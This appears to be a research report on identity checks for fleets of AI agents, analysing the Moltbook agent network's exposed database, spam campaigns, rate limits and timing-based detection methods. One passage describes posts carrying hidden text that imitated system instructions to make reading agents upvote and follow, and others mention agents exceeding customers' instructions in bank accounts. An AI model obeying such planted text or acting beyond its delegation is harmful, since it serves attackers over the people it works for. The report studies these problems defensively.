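# Identity Checks and Controls for Fleets of AI Agents Run by People

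## What an agent fleet is and what identity checks are meant to establish

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, websites or other programs. For example, a customer can have an agent open a browser, compare shops selling running shoes, fill in the order form and pay. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, runs it and can stop it. A fleet is many agents, or many accounts for agents, under one operator. Identity checks are the procedures that websites, banks and other services use to try to establish what kind of visitor they are dealing with, who is responsible for it and what it is allowed to do.

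A person can easily make a fleet by writing or starting an ordinary program that creates agents, or registers accounts for them, as fast as a site accepts registrations. People found that this was possible on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In this process, called scripted replication, the script does the copying, so the model needs to do far less than in autonomous replication, where an AI system makes and sustains running copies of itself without a person's help.

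### Models, instances and accounts

Agents are hard to count. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separated several layers that people tend to treat as one. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. The agent is a model with particular standing instructions (the system prompt), tools and credentials. A running instance is one process on one machine at one moment, and a single agent configuration can run as thousands of instances at once. Any of these can also carry a delegation, which is a person's grant of limited authority in a form that others can check.

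*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance more narrowly, limiting it to one user and one context window, which is the text available to the model. Under this definition, opening a new chat creates a new instance, and so does asking the chatbot to regenerate an answer.

An account is a service's record of a party it deals with, usually a name, a way of signing in, a history and some rights. One instance can use forty accounts or share a single account with many other instances. The number of accounts therefore doesn't show how many agents there are, and neither number shows how many operators there are. An agent can also use more than one model. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, choose among several as they work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

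It can be hard to tell who the operator is when a company hosts an agent for a customer. Lee noted in *The age of agents*, a post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, that bots no longer take direction only from their owners. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user of a Dot, an agent hosted by OpenAI, gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it can do on its own, while OpenAI supplies the model and a cloud computer. The user is therefore the operator and OpenAI is the service behind the agent, though OpenAI can also stop it. Companies in the field often call the service the operator, which blurs the difference between a popular product that gives ten million people one assistant each and one person running ten million assistants.

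### How many agents are in use

Consumer agents became a mass product in the autumn of 2026. Meta released its assistant Muse on 8 September, and by late October more than 10 million people had started using it in the United States and Canada alone, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*, which covers the same earnings call, reports that about a quarter of users use it daily and that Meta is building capacity for more than a billion people. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September for its more expensive plans and added them to the $20-a-month Plus plan in December. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). That figure is a rough upper limit on how many people could have a Dot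 and gives little indication of how many do.

Bots already generate more web traffic than people do. Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data showing that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages in June 2026. Business Standard's *Bots dominate web traffic as AI reshapes online threat landscape* reports that the security company Thales attributed 53% of traffic in 2025 to bots, with 13% coming from verified bots doing legitimate work and 40% from bad or unverified ones. Thales says bots overtook people in 2023, while Cloudflare says 2026, so each percentage is best treated as one company's estimate.

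Most bots are not agents. *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (Shrivastava, 2026) distinguishes crawlers, which collect pages wholesale, from fetchers, which retrieve a page to answer a user's question, and agents, which carry out tasks of several steps. Agents made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic at the end of 2025, according to figures from the bot-detection company HUMAN Security in TechRadar's *AI-driven traffic is the fastest-growing category of internet traffic*. Its competitor DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, but two of Meta's crawlers made half of them, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Agents driving a browser made 58.2 million requests in September, nearly five times August's number but still under 1% of an average month's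 total in that quarter.

Agents that come through an ordinary browser are also the easiest to miss, so the true share is probably higher. None of these figures measures the number of operators, so a million requests could have come from a million households or from one person with a script.

### Five questions about a visitor

A site that receives such traffic has five things to find out, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the rest:

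1. Is this software?
2. Which agent is it?
3. Who runs it?
4. What may it do?
5. How many others does the same operator run?

Even telling software from people is hard. Avani Wildani, formerly head of AI research at Cloudflare, told Wong and Ma (2026), in *Bots outnumber humans online*, that it is "a constant struggle" across the industry. A site that detects software still knows little about it. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and behaviour checks that many sites use against bots, detect non-humans without identifying them, as Chan and colleagues pointed out. A data-centre address used to be a fair sign of a scraper, but in a sample of Muse traffic that DataDome examined, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks, and many of those requests were made for shoppers. Maynard wrote in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*, for the network company Akamai, that a real customer's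 agent buying sneakers and a reseller's bot imitating one can look remarkably similar.

A site cannot reliably identify an agent from the name in a request alone, because anyone can copy a name. Some services attach a cryptographic signature. Dots sign their requests when they run in OpenAI's cloud, but not when they fall back on the customer's own computer. According to Maynard, Muse provides no verifiable agent identity.

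A site that can identify an agent may still know nothing about the person using it. Cloudflare illustrated this with a human assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients, an example retold in Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026). A bank notices that one of the clients is guessing passwords through her. The bank knows who Ezra is, but all it can do is ban her, which also locks out the other three clients.

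A bank completes identity verification when it establishes which real person is behind an account. Whether that client told her agent to move $5,000 this morning is a matter of authorization, the decision about which actions a known party may take. Maynard cited reporting by Axios that banks are finding outside agents in customers' accounts, some of which appear to go beyond what the customer asked for. Permission doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave either. Otsuka and colleagues observed that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

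The number of agents under one operator is the detail that current proposals most often omit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "traceable identity", under which others should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists more items for a useful identity record: the agent instance, the operator, the authorising human or process, the available tools, the scope of the delegation, its period of validity, and the evidence needed to reconstruct later actions. Neither includes the number of other agents the same operator runs. That omission is reasonable for a company tracking agents it knows it has. On a site open to the public, however, one party may be posing as many (a Sybil attack, in computer security), and even ten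 thousand complete and valid records would not rule that out.

The questions also don't have to be answered in order. A proof of personhood identifies a unique human anonymously, so a site could hold everyone to one account without learning their names. The Trusted Agent Delegation framework, which Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity proposed in November 2026, reflects this in its four levels of user identification. At the lowest level, the site gets no identifier for the user. A "session" identifier ties requests to one agent instance, and an "account" identifier links one user's requests over time. Only the highest level, "unique", stays the same for a person everywhere, using a government ID or a proof of personhood, according to Biometric Update. A person with fifty accounts has fifty account identifiers, so only "unique" is relevant to the size of a fleet. Commercial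 "know your agent" checks, named after banks' know-your-customer rules, combine several of the five questions in one product, so a buyer benefits from asking which ones.

### Keys, tokens, signatures and certificates

Nearly every technical answer to these questions relies on a credential, which is data that proves a claim about its holder. Authentication checks that a party holds the credential belonging to the identity it claims. Four kinds of credential matter for agents.

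An API key is a long secret string that a service issues to a customer whose programs will use it. (An API is the interface through which one program calls on another.) The program sends the key with each request, and the service looks up which customer it belongs to and bills them. The service treats anyone who has the key as that customer, which makes a leaked key dangerous. In September, OpenAI (2026) added expiry dates for its keys and a maximum lifetime that administrators can impose. Sharing keys creates another problem. If thirty agents share a key and one of them deletes a database, the key alone will not show which one did it. Otsuka and colleagues cited a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

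An access token is narrower. A service issues it after a person approves specific access, and it typically permits only that access for a limited time. For example, a token might let an agent read a calendar until this evening but not send mail. OAuth is the usual standard. People also give agents their passwords instead. Dots, for example, can sign in to websites with passwords saved in a manager such as 1Password. The sign-in then looks like the customer's own, with no trace of delegation to an agent.

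A public-key signature removes the need for a shared secret. The holder has two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The holder computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone alters one character of the message, the check fails. The holder never sends the private key, so a site that verifies a signature gains nothing it could use to impersonate the signer. A successful check proves that someone with the private key signed the message, but not who that was. It also can't show that the signer has only one key pair, since a script can generate ten thousand pairs in seconds.

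A certificate is a statement that a given public key belongs to a given party, signed by an issuer who has checked this. Browsers rely on certificates whenever they open a secure (HTTPS) page. A certificate is only as reliable as the issuer's check. For an ordinary website, the issuer checks that the party controls the domain name, but not that the party is honest. If the issuer learns that the matching private key has leaked, it can revoke the certificate, which cancels it before it expires.

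### IDs for AI systems

In 2024, two years before the consumer products appeared, Chan and colleagues proposed combining such tools into an identity for each agent. At the time, a few commercial systems could search the web and send email. They modeled the identity on an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular plane and which investigators can use to find its maintenance history. An AI system's ID would likewise identify the instance and include documentation of the system, a database of past incidents, and links to any instances that created it or that it created.

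An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, which an encrypted connection prevents. They might also forge an ID in another issuer's name, which a signature check detects. Or they might attach a genuine ID to their own agent. Preventing this requires cryptographically binding the ID to the outputs of the specific instance it was issued for.

In the ID proposal by Chan and colleagues, the links between instances come closest to addressing fleets. In one scenario, a user sets an agent to making scam calls, the agent creates sub-agents with several different AI companies, and the police follow the links from any one call back to the agent and user behind the rest. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that users could evade this by running their own agents outside any company's ID scheme, copying text by hand from one instance to the next to break the link, or lending an ID to someone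 else. The links also fail if a script registers ten thousand agents, because none of them descends from another and their common parent is a program that never had an ID. Only an identifier for the user could then connect the agents, and Chan and colleagues thought such identifiers might be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. They recommended trying IDs first where agents move money or contact people, and keeping services open to agents without IDs.

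### Three visitors to one shop

An online shoe shop that publishes customer reviews might have three visitors. The first is a customer's personal assistant. The second is a delivery firm whose 10,000 service agents each look after some of the shop's parcels. The third is a spammer with 10,000 accounts, paid to praise a brand of boots.

| Question | Customer with one assistant | Delivery firm with 10,000 agents | Spammer with 10,000 accounts |
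|---|---|---|---|
| Is this software? | Yes, though the shop may have to guess | Yes, and the firm declares it | Yes, behind an ordinary browser |
| Which agent is it? | The assistant of a known service, if that service signs | Number 4,417, with its own key | A different and consistent identity for each account |
| Who runs it? | A woman with a card and a delivery address | The firm, under contract | Ten thousand invented people |
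| What may it do? | Buy one pair of shoes for up to $150 | Read orders and change delivery dates | Post reviews, like any account holder |
| How many others are there? | None | 9,999, all on the firm's list | 9,999, which the shop cannot connect |

The firm and the spammer run fleets of the same size, so size cannot be what makes the spammer's fleet objectionable. Large numbers are normal in business. Otsuka and colleagues cited an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies' systems, which found 144 of them for every human one. That category includes plain scripts and services as well as agents. The delivery firm's agents cause no trouble because the shop knows whose they are, can hold the firm to its contract and can switch off agent number 4,417 without affecting the rest.

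The spammer's accounts are harder to fault individually, because each has a name and a history and does only what the shop allows any customer to do. If the shop examined one closely, it might find a false name, but plenty of honest people shop under false names too. The accounts do harm together, because readers take ten thousand reviews for the opinions of ten thousand people. The shop's limit of one review per customer does not prevent this.

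## How one person comes to run thousands of agents

A spammer can run 10,000 accounts without 10,000 computers or much skill. A fleet needs five things: a configuration that someone can copy, a site where anyone can register, a credential that the site issues automatically, a scheduler that wakes the agents, and a supply of model calls (the requests to an AI model that produce an agent's text and decisions). A site can put a check in front of most of these. Without a check, the operator can get them with almost no money or effort.

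Moltbook is the best-documented example. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and he invited humans to watch. It started with hardly any checks, and security researchers began examining it within days. Meta bought it in March.

### The five ingredients

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent going on its owner's machine. People write a few text files that give the agent its character. The security company 10a Labs reported in *When Agents Talk* (2026) that one file sets out beliefs and personality, another the recurring tasks, and a third what the agent should remember between sessions. Anyone can copy these files, and a script can change the name in each copy. Moltbook did not check whether a new agent duplicated an existing one. Such a check would have been hard to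 design because honest owners also describe their agents in similar ways. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues found in *Form Without Function* (2026) that 62% of the agents they studied described themselves in terms of AI or technology, and 18% as helpers or assistants.

The instructions for joining were a text file too. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced parts of it on his blog, including commands for registering an account and for reading and writing posts. The file was written for the agent, so an owner only had to point the agent to it. Registration took one API call and required no sign-in. It also had no rate limit, which would have capped how many requests the site accepted from one source in a given time. Moltbook asked for evidence of a person only after the account existed, when the owner "claimed" the agent by email and with a post on X. An agent that nobody claimed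 still counted as registered.

According to *Hacking Moltbook*, an account of the site's database by the cloud security company Wiz, every registered agent's record contained an API key. Moltbook issued these keys at registration without verifying identity, so a script that registered 10,000 agents would have received 10,000 valid keys.

OpenClaw supplies the scheduler, called a heartbeat, so an operator doesn't have to be present, however large the fleet. Moltbook's file had instructions for agents to return at intervals of four hours or more, fetch the latest instructions from the site and follow them. On 5 February the site shortened the interval to 30 minutes. Willison worried that the site's owner, or anyone who broke into the site, could change those instructions for every agent at once. A site can't inspect a timer on somebody else's computer. It can limit how often an account acts,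 but Moltbook opened without such limits.

Model calls are the only part of running a fleet that always costs money. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes wakes 48 times a day, so a fleet of 10,000 needs at least 480,000 calls a day, and its operator has to buy them or run a model on their own hardware. This expense might have kept fleets small if Moltbook had made sure that there was a model behind each account, but Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to tell an AI from a person with a script. An operator could therefore avoid the expense by using a script to post the same sentence from every account.

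### What Wiz found in the database

Wiz's researchers browsed Moltbook like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Such a key is normally harmless because the database has rules limiting which records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so the key gave access to all of it. Schlicht had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and had left that to AI.

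The exposed records included 1.5 million agent API keys, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for OpenAI accounts. Anyone who copied an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts without any agent's key, which Wiz tested on one post. While the database was open, the name on a post was therefore weak evidence of which agent had written it, and even weaker evidence of which person was responsible. Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last of the exposed tables a little over three hours later. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently.

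The database also listed about 17,000 owners. Wiz divided the 1.5 million agents by that number, got 88 agents per person, and concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

### Does 88 to 1 describe real fleets?

The division is correct, but the ratio is poor evidence for that conclusion. One reason is that Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, had made a large share of the agents himself. He wrote on X on 31 January, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that his own OpenClaw agent had just registered 500,000 users. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* gives the figure as "400,000+", without a source. In *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Nagli said he had directed his agent to register a million.

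The best figure for 31 January is 500,000, because Nagli gave it himself that day. The million may be a later total. The AI Times' *Security Researcher Exposes Critical Moltbook Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 500,000 accounts for a single run and about a million altogether, which would explain the difference, though the site is a weak source. Wiz published a mean of 88 agents per owner without subtracting any of these accounts. Subtracting 500,000 lowers the mean to about 59. If the full million was already in the database when Wiz counted, subtracting it lowers the mean to about 29.

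A mean also hides the spread. If 16,999 owners had one agent each and one owner had the other 1,483,001, the mean would still be 88, though no owner would have close to 88 agents. Later data suggest that Moltbook was closer to this pattern than to one of 17,000 people with 88 agents each. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected agent profiles up to 9 March and found 106,916 different X accounts linked to them. Only eight of those accounts were linked to more than one agent, although *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) states that the site allowed one human account to control hundreds.

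Most of the 1.5 million agents probably had no owner on record. Only about 39,500 accounts had posted anything by 13 February, according to *When Agents Talk*. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 175,036 agents that had posted or commented by 29 March. A month later, Moltbook's own counter showed nearly 2.9 million registered agents and listed about 205,000 of them as human-verified. If the proportions were similar in January, the ratio of 88 agents per owner mostly reflects empty registrations that nobody claimed. It is unclear who made them, apart from Nagli's.

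The word "owner" also needs care, because it means an X account, not a person whose identity anyone has checked. For example, O'Reilly created a verified Moltbook account linked to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*.

One person with a hundred X accounts would appear in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data as a hundred owners, so the near-perfect match they found between X accounts and agents does not prove their claim that Moltbook had "no bot farms". Their figures are consistent with one person holding many accounts, since 71% of the linked X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers. Li also found agents with numbered names like "MoltBot_1" and "MoltBot_2", which suggests that somebody registered them in batches.

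Other evidence suggests that not all of the owners' X accounts were throwaways. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) examined the X accounts behind 1,494 selected agents and found that 357 of the profiles, about a quarter, linked to a personal website or link page. The agents had passed several filters, so the sample may favour committed owners. Moltbook probably had both many hobbyists with one agent each and an unknown number of people who each had several blank accounts. The count of 17,000 owners could be too high, because one person can hold many X accounts, or too low, because it omits people who registered agents without claiming them.

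### Five thousand posts in one minute

10a Labs examined 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first seventeen days and found two spam campaigns, both on 31 January, from two accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman. Together the campaigns produced 7,179 posts, about 3% of the sample.

The first campaign repeated a slogan offering "karma for karma" (karma is the site's score for popular accounts). It began with a single post at 04:24 UTC, apparently a test. A burst of 199 posts followed within one minute at 15:49, and another of 4,999 at 16:06, or 83 a second. The second campaign looked like a friendly greeting but contained hidden text that imitated system instructions and told any agent reading it to upvote and follow. It had 1,884 posts, 1,018 of them in one minute. This campaign depended on the other agents being real, since the hidden instructions could work only on software that reads posts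 and acts on them.

10a Labs thought one operator was probably behind both accounts. The names and texts support that, but the accounts' API keys were in the exposed database that Wiz found, and Moltbook did not secure that table until 23:29 that evening. Somebody else could have been using one or both accounts.

The paper also contradicts itself about whether the campaigns got past Moltbook's verification measures. Its summary of implications says that a few actors did so, but its discussion section says that the campaigns took place before Moltbook introduced its CAPTCHA. The second account fits the dates, so the campaigns are evidence of what happens without a check and can't show how well the later one worked.

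They also show when an operator needs a fleet. Without a limit on posts per account, two accounts can publish as many posts as thousands would. On 8 February Moltbook limited new agents to three posts in their first 24 hours. Under that rule, publishing 4,999 posts in a day would take 1,667 new accounts. This is a real obstacle if each account takes some effort to register. Otherwise, the operator's script only has to run a slightly longer loop.

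### New keys, new limits and a puzzle

Closing the database did not cancel the keys that people might already have copied from it. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's authentication token before coming back at around 13:25 UTC on 3 February. Li, whose study is mainly about the timing of posts, gives the start of the shutdown as 31 January in some places and 1 February in another, but only 1 February fits a 44-hour gap.

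The reset revoked every key, including stolen ones, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. This dealt with impersonation but not with fleets, because an operator with many accounts could reconnect them like anyone else. Li attributes 131,399 comments, 32% of all those in his initial sample, to four accounts, which posted nearly all of them on 5 February, two days after the restart.

The limits that followed had mixed results. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files with activity on the site before and after each change. A limit of 100 comments a day, introduced on 31 January, had no visible effect in their data. The rules of 8 February also limited new agents to 20 comments and one new community in their first day, and average first-day activity fell by 88%, from about 33 actions to four. Nearly all of the fall was in comments. Average first-day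 posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, still above the nominal maximum of three, so the site may not have enforced the post limit strictly.

These limits apply to each account separately, so an operator can post more by registering more accounts. With 10,000 new accounts making three posts each, an operator could publish 30,000 posts on the first day. In the week after the change, new agents joined nearly three times as fast as in the week before. The site was still growing quickly, so the increase may be unrelated to the rule.

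Moltbook then added a CAPTCHA that required each agent to solve a mathematical puzzle before its post became publicly visible. Most sites use CAPTCHAs to keep software out, but Moltbook was meant for software agents. *When Agents Talk* dates the check to early February, while Zerhoudi and colleagues first found it in the instruction file of 25 February. Both could be right, since Moltbook may have run the check before documenting it. Some posts from the week before that file already carried labels such as "verified" or "pending".

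A solved puzzle shows at most that someone could do the arithmetic or had access to a model when the post went up. 10a Labs noted that people could solve the puzzle by hand or have a script pass it to a language model. A solution doesn't show who the operator is or how many other accounts they have. Requiring a puzzle for each post does restore a little of the effort that Moltbook's original design had removed.

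In the week after 25 February, the number of posts on Moltbook rose from about 12,200 to 31,600 a day, and the share that Moltbook flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that the puzzle had failed in practice. The share of posts with "verified" status fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, but this works out at about 7,300 verified posts a day before and 8,700 after. Unverified "pending" posts went from about 3,500 to 21,100 a day. If pending posts really stayed out of public view, the puzzle held back most of the increase. However, Moltbook also loosened its rules on following other agents on 25 February, so we can't separate the two effects.

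### A fleet on a site that does check

Moltbook was an experiment, and a flood of slogans there did little damage. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, treated it as a warning about large-scale fraud and influence operations. Companies already run fleets of AI personas on social networks where the audience is human.

One of them is Doublespeed, a start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which uses AI-generated personas to advertise products on TikTok. In December 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had broken into Doublespeed's systems and obtained a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts. About 200 of these were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. It is unclear how autonomous each persona was, so some may not be agents in the full sense.

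The hacker also gained control of more than 1,000 smartphones. Doublespeed used them because large social networks look for signs that many accounts share one machine, and activity from a physical phone looks more like an ordinary person's. Nagli registered half a million accounts on Moltbook without any phones, while Doublespeed, a funded company, was running hundreds on TikTok. The checks had made each account far more expensive, but Doublespeed still found the accounts worth paying for.

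## Telling from behaviour whether a person or a schedule is in control

Outside researchers can see what an account posts and when, but usually not who registered it or which machine it runs on. In several 2026 studies, researchers tried to infer from the posts and their timing whether a person was directing an agent, whether it ran on a schedule, and whether one operator was behind several accounts. Much of this work used Moltbook, where posts were public and carried exact times, and many agents became active at set intervals.

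### Measuring how regular an account is

The coefficient of variation (CoV) is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by the mean gap. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical gap lies from the mean. Dividing by the mean makes an account that posts every ten minutes comparable with one that posts every ten hours.

Suppose the gaps between an account's posts are 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours, which looks like software on a four-hour timer. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 0.04. Another account has gaps of 0.2, 9, 0.5, 14 and 1.3 hours, which looks like somebody posting when they feel like it. Its mean is 5.0 hours and its standard deviation about 5.5, so its CoV is about 1.1.

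If posts occur at random at a steady average rate, the gaps between them have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 1. A value well below 1 means that something is spacing the posts out, and a value well above 1 means that they come in bursts.

### Li's study of Moltbook

Li applied this measure to Moltbook's first weeks. Li reasoned that an agent left alone on the site's original schedule, with visits at least four hours apart, would post at fairly even intervals, and that an owner telling it to post immediately would make the intervals less even. Li therefore classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as leaning autonomous, those above 1.0 as showing human influence, and the rest as ambiguous. Li used only posts in the calculation because agents often comment in reaction to someone else.

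Li published an early version of the study and then extended it from ten days of data to fourteen. The two versions give quite different pictures:

| | Early version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Authors | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts an author needed to be classifiable | 3 | 5 |
| Classifiable authors | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| CoV below 0.5 | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| CoV from 0.5 to 1.0 | 36.6% | 29.9% |
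| CoV above 1.0 | 36.9% | 54.8% |

*When Agents Talk* cites Li for an estimate that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence. The figure is 54.8% of the accounts Li could classify. That is 5,387 accounts, just under 10% of the total, because 82% posted fewer than five times and were excluded. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for fleets, since an operator with 10,000 accounts could publish four posts from each, 40,000 in all, and none of the accounts would be counted.

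Li also looked for the first account to post about each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. In the early version, three of those accounts were irregular, one was in the middle band and two had posted too little to classify. Li concluded that people had largely staged the episodes. That may be true, but the timing is weak evidence for it, because 26.5% of accounts were in the regular band and four accounts picked at random would include no regular one about 29% of the time.

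### Does anything confirm the classification?

Li had no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted, so nobody has measured the method's error rate. Li instead looked for agreement with other signs. A language model scored every post for marks of human influence, such as advertising or a statement that a task was done. Li also checked the X account behind each agent, treating an account with no followers as a possible throwaway.

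Content and ownership were almost unrelated to timing. Cramér's V measures the association between two classifications, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). In the extended version, it was 0.04 both between timing and content and between timing and ownership. The early version had presented these kinds of evidence as confirmation, but the extended version treats them as separate dimensions of behaviour and bases its argument mainly on Moltbook's shutdown.

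Li expected agents under close human direction to return first after the 44 hours offline. Among the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

The 36.9% comes from the early sample, in which 2,877 of 7,807 authors had a CoV above 1.0. In the extended sample, the overall share is 54.8%. If the 87.7% still holds there, its difference from the overall share shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33.

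A worse problem is that the shutdown itself makes accounts look irregular. Any agent that posted both before and after it has a gap of at least 44 hours in its record. An agent that otherwise posts exactly every four hours, with 18 ordinary gaps and one of 44 hours, has a CoV of about 1.5, so Li's thresholds would class it as human-influenced although nobody prompted it. They would misclassify any such agent with between two and 76 ordinary gaps. Li's description of the calculation includes no correction for this.

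Agents that came back within six hours had probably posted before the shutdown, so most of their posting records would include the long gap. The overall figure also includes accounts that posted only before the shutdown or only after it, which don't have that gap. Some of the difference between 87.7% and 36.9% would therefore appear even if timing were unrelated to human prompting.

Returning early is also ambiguous. Every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so a quick return is a sign of an attentive owner, but it doesn't show whether that owner then dictated the posts or let the agent post on its timer.

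The results also depend on the period measured. When Li recalculated over shorter periods, the share of accounts in the regular band ranged from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% after the restart. Li attributes the swings to new accounts arriving and to longer observation revealing more irregularity. Moltbook's switch to half-hourly visits on 5 February also distorted the measure. An agent that posted every four hours for three days, then every half-hour for three more, would have a CoV of about 1.2 even though it followed its instructions exactly.

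### Timers without AI and agents without rhythm

An account that posts regularly need not involve AI at all. A small script can post the same sentence every four hours, and the account's CoV will be close to zero. Li argued that a regular pattern is hard to fake because a person would have to keep it up over dozens of posts, but a timer can do this easily. Li also acknowledged, in a list of limitations, that operators could schedule their prompts. Even when a model writes the posts, a person chose the interval and usually wrote the file that gives the agent its character. A low CoV is therefore good evidence that the posts are scheduled, but this does not establish that the agent is autonomous.

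A high CoV is not good evidence of a person either, because an agent that wakes on a schedule may not post every time. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time has a CoV of about 0.71, in the ambiguous band, without any human involvement. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to count as regular.

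Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same measure on Moltbook but took irregular timing as a sign of automation. They classed 99 of the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of their data as irregular, meaning a CoV of at least 0.7. They attributed this to automation because the irregularity came from rapid bursts separated by idle periods. The busiest agent posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Across all 100 agents, 26% of gaps were shorter than a second.

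The two studies differ partly because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, while Li left them out and also discarded gaps under a second. But the disagreement is mainly about what irregularity means. A person who prompts an agent now and then produces uneven gaps, and so does a script that sends hundreds of messages and stops. For example, Li found 118 identical posts with the "karma for karma" slogan, all from accounts in the most irregular class. Somebody was certainly behind that spam campaign, but they didn't type each post by hand.

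*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) offers a partial check, because its subjects were known to be software. It compared six AI agents that browse the web, measuring among other things the intervals between their requests to websites. Claude was fast and consistent across repeated trials, and Gemini was slow but evenly paced. ChatGPT and AutoGen, a framework for building agents, varied a great deal. The numbers aren't comparable with Li's, because these intervals fall within a single browsing session and Li's cover days of posting. But they show that software can be irregular without anyone prompting it at odd moments, and that timing may be more useful for telling one agent product from another than for detecting human control.

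Later users of timing data have mostly been more cautious. Long and Huang (2026), in *Manufactured Authenticity*, cited Li's approach when they studied 50,895 wallets that had launched cryptocurrencies on the site Pump.fun. They described regular timing only as "automation-consistent" and made no claim about who or what controlled a wallet. They grouped the wallets by how fast they launched coins and how repetitive the coins' descriptions were. Repeating this on random subsets of the wallets gave almost the same groups each time, which shows that the groups are stable but not that they correspond to kinds of operator. They therefore suggested that the site could show buyers how a coin's apparent activity came about, such as how many coins the same wallet had launched before, without having to decide whether a machine was responsible.

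In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) returned to Moltbook in April and May. The most active of the 3,479 accounts they studied published 6,384 posts in 15 days, an average of one every 3.4 minutes around the clock. Cha and Kim treated this volume of posting as evidence of automation, but they declined to label individual accounts and said they couldn't verify that every account was non-human.

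It doesn't always matter whether a person or a schedule was in control. The findings of *When Agents Talk* about malicious posts hold in both cases, because if an agent obeys an instruction to hand over a password, the danger is the same whether a person or a model wrote the instruction.

### Finding accounts that act together

An investigator looking for a fleet has to compare accounts. The clearest case on Moltbook is the four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments in Li's early sample. Li found them by ranking accounts by number of comments, then tested whether they were connected by looking at the 877 posts on which at least two of them had commented. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Nearly all the posts they targeted had fewer than ten upvotes.

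Li's conclusion that one person controlled all four accounts is probably right, though the timing doesn't show who that person was. The accounts commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, on average, and unrelated bots with delays that long would seldom comment within 12 seconds of each other. A single script working through a list of posts with several accounts explains the pattern better. Close timing would be weaker evidence if the accounts had commented sooner. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, among Moltbook posts that received any comment, the median wait for the first was 55 seconds, so two unrelated bots watching the same feed could easily comment seconds apart.

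In Li's extended data, the four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5%. Li attributes the fall to intervention by the platform in the abstract, but the body of the paper shows only that the accounts stopped after 5 February, which would also have happened if their operator had switched off the script.

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) takes a more general approach that starts without any suspects. It searches 30 days of Moltbook data for episodes in which at least five agents commented or voted on the same item within ten minutes. It then builds a network that links two agents if they took part in the same episode, and strengthens the link with each further episode they shared. One shared episode means little, since both agents may just have seen a popular post, but accounts that repeatedly appear together on different posts are more suspicious.

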